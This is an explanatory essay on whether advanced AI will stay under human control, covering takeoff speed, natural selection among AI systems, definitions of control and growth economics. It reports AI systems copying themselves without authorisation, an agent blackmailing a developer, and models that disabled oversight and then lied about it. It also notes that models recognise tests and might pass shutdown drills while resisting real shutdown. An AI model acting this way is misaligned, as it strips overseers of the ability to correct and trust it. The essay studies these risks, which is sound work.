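# Will Advanced AI Stay Under Human Control? Arguments from Economic Growth, Natural Selection and Sudden Takeoff

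## The question, its history and the two camps

AI systems may one day do nearly every kind of work better and more cheaply than people. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have long asked whether people would then keep control. Control can mean anything from the power to switch off one machine to the power to steer a whole society. One answer, the growth-and-selection view, is that competition, incentives and natural selection among many actors determine whether people keep control, and that they could lose it even if no AI system ever rebelled. The rival discontinuity view is that AI's abilities jump so sharply that a single project wins or loses control before those slow pressures matter.

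No technology has yet outperformed people at nearly everything, so all the evidence is indirect. Some writers extrapolate from economic history, and others model how AI might speed up AI research. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relied on general theory. He argued that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, so one might predict which traits selection will favour in AI without knowing how engineers will build it. The comparison makes the method look a little stronger than it is, because astronomers could check their predictions against a long record of eclipses, and no such record exists for AI populations.

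### Doubling time and takeoff

Much of the argument about speed uses doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. At a steady growth rate of *g* per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent. World output doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which corresponds to growth of about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. If a parliament needs three years to pass a law, the economy grows by about 9% in that time at today's pace, but would become eight times larger with a one-year doubling time.

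Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA distinguishes takeoff from timelines, meaning how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. A person can think advanced AI is forty years away and still expect takeoff to last only a week.

A gradual takeoff takes years and is visible in the economy as it happens, while a sharp takeoff happens too fast for anyone outside to react. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in Astral Codex Ten, proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Takeoff can also be local, with progress concentrated in one project, or distributed over many competing ones. Either speed can occur with either pattern, though people tend to pair gradual with distributed and sharp with local. One firm could pull ahead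 of all the others over a decade, or a dozen laboratories using similar methods could cross the same threshold within weeks of each other.

### Natural selection outside biology

The growth-and-selection view needs a version of Darwin's theory that does not depend on genes. The usual choice comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced natural selection to three conditions:

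- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential success:** the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity:** parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population changes as long as these conditions hold. Lewontin stressed that he had specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes, and that individuals need not compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth are under selection if one divides faster. Philosophers of biology still argue over how general the conditions are, mostly over the role of random drift, though *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes them as a generally accepted summary.

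An experiment that Lewontin reported shows how fast a population can change. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When they added a substance that hinders copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers and supplies never ran short, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 42,000 to one after an hour. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The three conditions therefore establish that a population will change, but the direction depends on its surroundings, which the experimenters chose in this case.

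Hendrycks's example of natural selection outside biology is web browsers. Browsers differed in their features, programmers built each version out of the last, and users downloaded some far more than others. Chrome spread, and Microsoft issued its final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Fitness here means only how well a browser spreads, not how good it is. Internet Explorer, for example, lasted for years partly because Microsoft prevented users from removing it.

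### From Butler to evolvable AI

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius", he described a mechanical kingdom descended from the lever, in which the pocket watch was a smaller descendant of the thirteenth-century clock. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. Butler thought people were making their own successors, and that machines would eventually control people while feeding them well and treating them kindly, as people do with horses and dogs.

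Butler also saw the objection that machines cannot reproduce without us. He thought they might gain that ability one day, since people had an interest in giving it to them, but he considered the prospect very remote. He still expected machines to gain supremacy as more and more people spent their days tending and improving them. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant seriously, but he did describe a loss of control in which no machine intends anything. He later reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as John Osborne notes in an entry on its publication.

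The discontinuity view goes back instead to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. When Yudkowsky quoted the passage decades later, he left out that condition, even though it states the problem of control. Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that it would be built within the twentieth century. The writer Vernor Vinge repeated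 this forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but it did not come true.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, contributed to both lines of thought. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that unchecked competition might favour beings who lack most of what makes life worth living. He considered one remedy, a singleton, which is one authority at the highest level that can prevent rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he focused mostly on the possibility that one project gains a decisive lead. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days and slow if decades to centuries.

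Between those two works, the two camps debated each other directly. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether generally intelligent AIs would improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". According to LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, they debated again live in June 2011. The institute collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. According to Astral Codex Ten, that is less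 likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading, but the case for gradual change does not depend on it.

Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018 with his post *Takeoff Speeds*, while still giving a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described how people could lose influence to AI without a sudden coup. That post separated the claim that takeoff will be gradual from the claim that it will be safe, which readers often treat as the same.

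Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, put the Darwinian case in its modern form in 2023. He argued that competition among firms and militaries makes natural selection a major influence on AI development, and that selection tends to produce selfish agents, which spread at the expense of others whether or not they intend to. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich replied that natural selection theory is a limited guide to advanced AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, focused more on society than on the character of AI systems. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function, and that this need weakens as AI replaces human labour and thought.

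In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, asked when AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution in the full sense. They distinguished a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. An announcement from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that evolving AI could be dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence, noting that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

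### What AI systems already do

In 2026, a further exchange addressed how near all this is. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argued that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, and that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in *Reply to Boudry* that some existing systems had copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and that others had exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They also cited a report that an AI agent had blackmailed a software developer, and an assessment of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. They conceded that evolution had produced none of this behaviour. Self-copying supplies reproduction and heredity, but Lewontin's conditions also require variants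 that spread at different rates, and exact copies do not vary. Still, the trend Hendrycks described in 2023, in which firms and governments give AI increasingly complex tasks that people used to do, does not require self-copying.

### Who holds which position

The table lists the main positions. Its last column shows whether each holder thinks losing control would be bad. People can disagree about this even when they agree on how control would be lost.

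| Who | What would end human control | How fast | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | More adaptive successors in a competitive world | Gradual, across the whole economy | Not much worse than other futures |
| Hendrycks | Competition that favours selfish AI | Gradual spread, then very fast AI generations | Yes, possibly catastrophic |
| Christiano | Political and economic competition among many actors | Probably gradual; about a one-third chance of fast | Yes |
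| Kulveit and colleagues | Many small replacements of people by AI | Incremental, but in effect irreversible | Yes, an existential catastrophe |
| Müller and colleagues | AI that evolves outside human control | Possibly soon, before human-level AI | Yes |
| Boudry | Loss of human control over AI reproduction | Not close | Yes, if it happened |
| Yudkowsky | An intelligence explosion | Sharp: hours to a few years | Yes, probably human extinction |
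| Bostrom | One project's decisive lead, or unchecked evolution | Fast if the lead is decisive | Yes, for most outcomes |

Hanson and Hendrycks are the clearest case. Both expect many AI systems rather than one, think in terms of competition and selection, and can imagine a future in which today's kind of human no longer decides much. Hendrycks concluded that this process will probably do us more harm than good. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson did not think AI would destroy much more value than other future scenarios would. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview on The Trajectory podcast, he was more worried that present civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will give way to something that can still adapt.

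His reasons are clearest in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson took the book's central argument to be roughly that training or selection tells us little about what a mind will want later, so a powerful AI will want strange things and will kill us to get them. He objected that this argument would condemn any descendants who change, including human ones. He responded to the point that AI would change faster by saying that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time as such. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs his wider complaint as that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more murderous and to have worse values, both of which Hanson denies.

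The reply is weaker against Hendrycks than against Yudkowsky. Hendrycks argues that selection makes some traits predictable, including deception and power-seeking, and that these are bad for people. He does not claim that it leaves an AI's wants unpredictable. Hanson therefore needs a different defence against him, that human descendants under similar competition would turn out no better. AI successors may not seem like a special loss when compared with remote descendants whose values have drifted far from ours. But clock time matters a good deal for people alive during the transition, since they could lose their livelihoods, political influence or lives within a few years.

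## Three things that human control of AI can mean

Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Kulveit all warn that people could lose control of AI, but they mean different things by control. Yudkowsky fears a machine that nobody can stop. Hendrycks worries about which kinds of AI will become common. Kulveit and his colleagues worry about whether economies and states will keep serving people. People could lose any one of these kinds of control and keep the other two, at least for a while.

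| Kind of control | What people can do | What would show that they have lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a system | Correct, redirect or stop a particular AI system | They try every means they have of stopping or changing it, and it carries on |
| Control of the population | Decide which AI systems to copy, change and keep running | They decide to end a kind of AI, and it goes on running and spreading |
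| Control of society's direction | Steer the economy, the state and culture by their preferences | They vote and spend for years in favour of a change, and outcomes do not respond |

Control of a system is an ability, so if nobody has ever tried to stop the system, there is little evidence of whether humans control it. A shutdown drill provides better evidence, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. A model could therefore shut down in every drill and still resist a real attempt to stop it.

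The test for human control of society's direction is harder to apply. Governments already ignore majorities on many questions, so one ignored preference does not show that people have lost control. A lasting fall in how closely outcomes follow what people want would be better evidence. AI could also change the preferences themselves. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive content. If a culture shapes people's tastes and then satisfies them, outcomes will match preferences even though people have little control over society's direction.

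The definition in the table requires only that people's preferences make a difference, so it can be met even if, as some would object, nobody has ever controlled a whole society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of this objection from Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, are already close to control.

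Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people's preferences matter today through votes, purchases and institutions' need for human labour. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century. Neither figure measures control directly. If people lived on dividends, labour's share could fall to zero while their spending still determined what firms produced.

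### How published definitions differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which refers instead to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a model ignored shutdown commands for an hour until engineers cut the power, that would fit the European wording but not the report's, because the engineers regained control easily.

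*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By this definition, if a thief steals a model and runs it successfully, the developer has lost control of that copy, even though the thief controls it. The definition also seems too strict in including prediction, because programmers cannot predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than they do, but they can easily turn it off.

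Both works focus on AI that actively escapes or resists oversight, and set aside cases where people willingly hand over decisions. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They rated autonomous replication, the property closest to control of the population, as "speculative" because one study supported it and one did not. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the ratings are already dated. The studies also provide almost no evidence about control of society's direction, which people could lose without any system resisting them.

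Chin and colleagues define control much more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of their examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Every chatbot may have done exactly what its user asked, but the courts can no longer do their job. The definition is so broad that almost any frustrated aim could count as a loss of control, and they accept that such losses have existed for a long time. They therefore insist on asking who is in control, and at what level.

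A separate literature on "meaningful human control" grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes an influential version by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology, which sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand its abilities and possible effects.

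Neither condition requires an off switch. A sealed device that nobody could stop could meet both if it responded to the right reasons and its designer understood it, while a machine with a working switch would fail if nobody understood it. The European definition would probably count only the second machine as under control, because it concerns what people can do to a model rather than what they understand about it. Liu and Xu narrow the gap between the two definitions by also requiring that people be able to intervene.

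### Control compared with alignment, ownership and power

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as the people it serves intend and shares the aims they intend it to have. Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because safety measures could contain a misaligned system. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The researchers remained in control throughout because the mechanisms were simulated. Uuk and colleagues caution that measures strong enough for one system may fail against a more capable one.

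Alignment guarantees human control only if the developers want the system to stay correctable and the means of correcting it work. A founder could build an AI to manage a charity's endowment and make it ignore all later instructions so that no trustee can raid the fund. The AI would do what its developer intended, but nobody could correct it if the charity's needs changed. An aligned AI on a space probe could also become uncorrectable by accident if the probe's radio receiver broke.

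Legal ownership gives people the right to control an AI system, but not necessarily the ability. A firm that releases a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, may still own the model but cannot recall the copies. People could also keep considerable wealth, perhaps through shares or state payments, while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs.

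Human control of AI can also mean control by only a few people. Imagine a dictator whose AI systems all obey him. He can stop any of them and decide which to copy, and society follows a human's preferences, his own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not class this as loss of control, because the systems are not outside "anyone's" control, yet everyone else has lost nearly all their influence. Control of society's direction therefore has to mean control by people broadly. Kulveit and colleagues likewise distinguish power that concentrates in a small group from power that passes to AI. Remedies for the two problems can conflict, since putting all AI under one authority might make dangerous systems easier to stop but leave everyone else at that authority's mercy.

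### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI manages a firm whose shareholders can dismiss it but cannot follow its decisions. They can stop the AI, but they may be unable to redirect it because they cannot tell which instruction would produce the result they want. 80,000 Hours imagines corporate boards that overrule their AI's advice and see the share price plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. Shareholders today often cannot follow human managers' decisions either, but they can rely on auditors and other people who do. If nobody understood the AI's management, the tracing condition would fail, and shareholders could only choose between AI managers by their results. Shareholders would still formally control the AI managers, but the ones that spread would be those that raised share prices.

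The next case is an off switch that works but that no company can afford to press. Take two rival companies that depend on similar AI, with invented profits:

| | Rival leaves AI on | Rival switches AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaves AI on | 80 | 150 |
| Company switches AI off | 20 | 90 |

Each company earns more by leaving its AI on, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 80 when they could have had 90. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar pressure on human oversight, because firms that insist on it could become uncompetitive. The two companies can still control their own AIs, since both switches work, but they have no way to act together. A law that made both switch off on the same day would solve their problem, but it would not help against an AI that resists being switched off.

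Definitions differ on whether this case counts as loss of control. Under the European one, it does not, because the ability to shut down the model remains. The words "extremely costly" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might cover it, but the report's summary says "no clear path to regaining control", and here the path is clear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) explicitly includes societies that cannot collectively decide to shut AI off. It classes this as accidental loss of control and recommends responses like circuit breakers. A circuit breaker would help only if it halted everyone at once, as those on stock exchanges do.

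The third case is a farmer who can prune, move or uproot every crop plant in his field but cannot keep down the weeds. He controls each weed he finds, in the sense that he can pull it up. But if the weeds double every month and he then pulls up 40% of them, they still increase by a fifth each month and are about nine times as numerous after a year. If their number multiplies by *R* between weedings, he must remove more than 1 − 1/*R* of them to reduce it. That is more than half if they double and more than nine-tenths if they increase tenfold. Control of a population thus depends on how fast it grows and how fast its members are removed, so showing that people can stop any given AI system does not show that they can control the whole population of AI systems.

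Among ordinary AI products, open-weight models are the most like weeds, though somebody still chooses to run most copies. AI that copied itself would not need anyone to make that choice. People might also spread it deliberately, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decisions to release highly agentic AI as one route to loss of control. But farmers still bring in harvests even though they have never eliminated weeds. How much the loss of control matters depends on what the uncontrolled systems do and how many resources they take.

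Finally, an heir might own an estate run by an AI that obeys every instruction he thinks to give. Under the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's scheme, which Uuk and colleagues adopt, this would count as explicit control, because the AI follows the heir's direct orders. Everything he does not think of would fall under delegated control, in which the AI does what it believes he would approve of. If the AI also writes the reports he reads, it affects what he thinks to ask, even if it never lies to him.

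*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between reasons close to an action, such as wanting to send a particular draft, and more distant ones. A system can follow the close reasons flawlessly but fail to follow the distant ones, as the heir's AI might if it sold each field he told it to sell while the estate became something he never wanted. One test would be to show him an independent account of the estate. If he immediately gave very different orders, he had much less control than the AI's perfect obedience suggested.

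### Which argument concerns which kind of control

The argument from an intelligence explosion concerns control of an individual system. Good's machine could improve itself until its makers could no longer correct it, and one such machine would be enough. The argument from natural selection concerns control of the AI population. Even if every AI had a working off switch, the kinds that spread might not be the ones people would choose. The argument from economic handover concerns control of society's direction, which people could lose as firms and governments gradually leave decisions to AI, even if every system always followed its instructions.

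Losing one kind of control does not always mean losing the others. A system that nobody could stop and that was powerful enough to govern would end all three kinds at once, but a rogue program on a few servers would leave the two broader kinds intact. Like the two companies, people who had lost control of society's direction might still have working off switches.

A good reply to one argument can therefore leave the others unanswered. If engineers made every AI system reliably obedient, that would largely answer the argument from an intelligence explosion, but 80,000 Hours and Kulveit and colleagues both hold that people could still lose their influence through handover. Boudry responds to the argument from natural selection by pointing out that people control AI reproduction. That does little against an intelligence explosion, because a single self-improving system needs no descendants.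 It also does little against handover, because the people choosing which AI to copy may choose whatever replaces workers most cheaply. A law reserving certain jobs for people might slow handover but would do nothing about a dangerous system in a laboratory.

A more ambitious reply, which 80,000 Hours lists among the objections, is that if people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced AI will help them with this one. An obedient AI could indeed explain a firm's strategy to its shareholders or help rival companies draft an agreement to switch off together. But the heir, who has an obedient AI, does not think to ask it for help, and the two companies may understand their problem and still be unable to solve it alone. AI can help only if people ask in time and still have institutions that can act on the answer.

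## The argument from the history of economic growth

Hanson's reasons for expecting many parties to share control of advanced AI start long before computers existed. His argument has five steps:

1. World output has grown in a few long eras, or growth modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time.
2. Each change of mode, first from foraging to farming and then from farming to industry, made the economy double something like a hundred times as fast.
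3. Machines that can replace human labour may start another mode.
4. After past changes the gains spread to many parties, and early movers gained less of an advantage each time.
5. No single AI project should therefore take over the world, and people will share and contest control through markets, property and law.

One can accept what Hanson claims about speed and still doubt what he concludes about control.

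### Fitting curves to two million years of output

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked them out from population figures. This method is reasonable for most of history, when consumption per person barely changed and so output rose roughly in line with population.

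In the May 2000 version, Hanson combined the modes with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* is the output of the old mode, *y* is the output of the new one, and *a* sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A large *a* makes the switch almost instant, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming competed with foraging for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other grow.

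| Mode | Doubling time | When it came to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times, compared with animal brain size |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times |

Hanson estimated the next doubling time by assuming that the next speed-up would match an earlier one. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the earlier speed-up factors of 144 and 246 gives 2.3 and 1.3 weeks. He got a third figure, 2.1 weeks, from the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years before the human lineage began to spread.

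The three figures are close to one another, but they depend heavily on the choice of curve. A plain sum of four exponentials fitted the data almost as well as the three-mode curve, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and it gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to four years. Hanson found its extra term, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, hard to interpret. He preferred the three-mode curve, although its fit is only slightly better.

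Hanson's own estimates also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected an economic doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, June 1998) used a different model, based on supply and demand for investment, and put the faster growth mode about a century and a half away. By December 2000, Hanson claimed only that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days within a century.

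Hanson also checked what his curves would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode curve predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060. He concluded that such curves are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

That conclusion now looks too generous. According to the formula, when two modes contribute equally, the economy grows at the average of their rates. For farming and industry in 2020, that average is about 5.7% a year, which doubles output every twelve and a half years. World output actually doubles about every 25 years, so nobody has yet observed the 6.3-year mode from which Hanson calculated the next one. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he started instead from an observed doubling time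 of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and forecast a new doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.

The deeper weakness is that three modes provide only two speed-ups, and their similar size could easily be a coincidence. The growth of animal brains adds a third, but brain size is not economic output. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admitted that data on the early eras are "pretty poor". He looked for support in archaeology, since his model requires growth to have accelerated smoothly before farming rather than jumping about 50,000 years ago. Stone-tipped spears turned out to be 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought. This suggests gradual change, but it would also fit continuous acceleration with no separate modes.

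Exponential curves, which assume a steady rate of growth, may be the wrong choice. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% a year once it reaches 200. Growth within a mode would then tend to slow over time. This finding weakens Hanson's assumption of steady growth but does not refute his fit, because his data reflect population growth as well as productivity.

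### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

Fitted curves do not explain why AI should start a new mode. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, tried to explain it with a standard growth model:

*Y* = *A* · *L*^α · *K*^β · *M*^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents set how much each input affects output. Hanson changed the model so that labour could come from humans or from machines intelligent enough to do the same work.

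Nobody builds intelligent machines while they cost too much. Ordinary computers complement human workers, so as computers improve, workers' tasks become more valuable and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, intelligent machines substitute for workers. An employer will not pay a person much more than a machine costs to do the same job, so wages start to fall along with the price of computers.

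The effect on growth follows from the formula for steady growth. If computer prices fall at a rate *d*, output grows at

(growth of *A* + α × human population growth + γ × *d*) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, so *d*, the rate at which those prices fall, is about 34.7% a year. Without intelligent machines, growth is (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and output doubles every 16 years. With intelligent machines, computers take over labour's exponent, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth is then (1 + 9.4) / 0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If only humans can do some jobs, and those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

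Over ten years at these rates, wages would fall to about 1/32 of their starting level, while a person who owned a fixed share of the economy would become about 90 times richer. Whether people do well in this model therefore depends on what they own when the change comes.

The switch can happen in some jobs before others. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared human jobs to land and machine ability to a rising sea. The water normally covers a little land at a time, and the remaining land becomes more valuable. But if most human jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small rise can flood nearly all of them. In one numerical example in the growth paper, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

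Wages might hold up better than this. *What about the horses* argues that engines replaced horses completely because the two were perfect substitutes, whereas humans and AIs are not, and that people who own AIs will spend some of the gains on human services. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* uses a simple production function to show that wages can be high even if production no longer needs human labour. A workforce that received 1% of an economy a thousand times larger than today's would earn about 17 times as much as one that receives 60% of today's economy. But that workforce would have a much smaller share of the spending that steers production, so high wages would not guarantee human control of society's direction.

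The growth paper also cited a projection, based on curves Hanson had fitted to historical data, that gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. That has not happened. The wage and growth results require machines to do nearly all the work that people do, but not by any particular date.

### Explosive growth and its bottlenecks

More recent growth theory reaches a similar result from the economics of ideas. An economy that doubles its workers, buildings and machines can double its output by duplicating what it already does. But the extra workers also produce new ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up, so output more than doubles. In the past, a larger economy could support more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger still. Today richer countries do not have more children, so the loop is broken. AI workers could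 restore it, because investors can turn output directly into more of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out when this loop leads to ever faster growth. They let output equal *A* × *K*^β, where *A* is productivity and *K* now includes AI workers, and assumed new ideas become harder to find as *A* rises. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β exceeds 1, where λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up discovery and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a published estimate of λ/φ, this holds for any β above about 0.68. Economists usually assume β is close to 1, since doubling all the inputs should double output.

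Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that growth could exceed 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, without any new ideas. This requires that an AI able to do one worker's job cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. From a rough estimate of the computation in a human brain and the price of AI chips in 2023, they put the cost at about $15,000, so a saving rate of only 20% would be enough. The calculation assumes that software already exists that works as well as a brain on the same amount of computation. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

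Their argument requires AI to do nearly everything, and Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), debated what happens if it cannot. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, used a model in which inventing anything requires many different tasks and nobody can skip one. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with one researcher on each, and progress normally raises output by 2% a year. Machines now do some of the tasks instantly. If the researchers they replace stay idle, progress does not speed up at all, because everyone still waits for the remaining tasks. If they retrain and share out the remaining tasks, progress speeds up as follows:

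| Tasks automated | Researchers per remaining task | Years of normal progress in one year | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 22% |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | about 620% |

Even automating half of research would only double growth, to 4%. Automating 90% would make progress ten times faster than normal, which most people would call explosive growth, but it may not last. Clancy assumed that each task takes 1% more work for every year of normal progress. If automation stopped at 90%, progress would then slow to five times the normal speed within ten years. Clancy thinks something like this explains why growth in the United States stayed near 2% through electrification, the chemical revolution and computers. People automated about 1% of tasks a year, which only offset the rising difficulty of the rest.

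Tamay Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks are seldom so strict. If AI could do three quarters of all tasks, he thought, ten times as many AI workers might have the same effect as doubling every human input. Any task that held up the economy would become very valuable, so firms would put enormous effort into automating it. Clancy pointed out that firms have had this incentive for a century without growth speeding up. He expected many small delays, since crops take time to grow, drugs need trials, regulators need persuading and some customers want to deal with a human. Besiroglu thought that if AI automates most work, there is a 65% chance that the economy will grow at ten times its historical rate for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%.

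Clancy's history is good evidence against explosive growth from partial automation, but it provides little evidence about an AI that does everything, because no earlier machine could. Bottlenecks also affect human control. If growth stays slow because some tasks still need people, the people who do them keep some bargaining power. They would lose it once AI could do their tasks too, which is also when growth would be fastest.

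### Why Hanson expects the gains to spread

In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued from past changes of mode that an AI in somebody's basement would not take over the world. He granted that early movers gain an advantage but thought it had shrunk with each change, for three reasons:

- **Fewer generations fit into one doubling of the economy.** Early movers therefore have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else before others catch up.
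- **Information spreads more easily.** Rivals can copy a new method, whereas a useful gene spreads only when its carriers leave more descendants.
- **Economies depend more on one another.** Britain industrialised first but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe.

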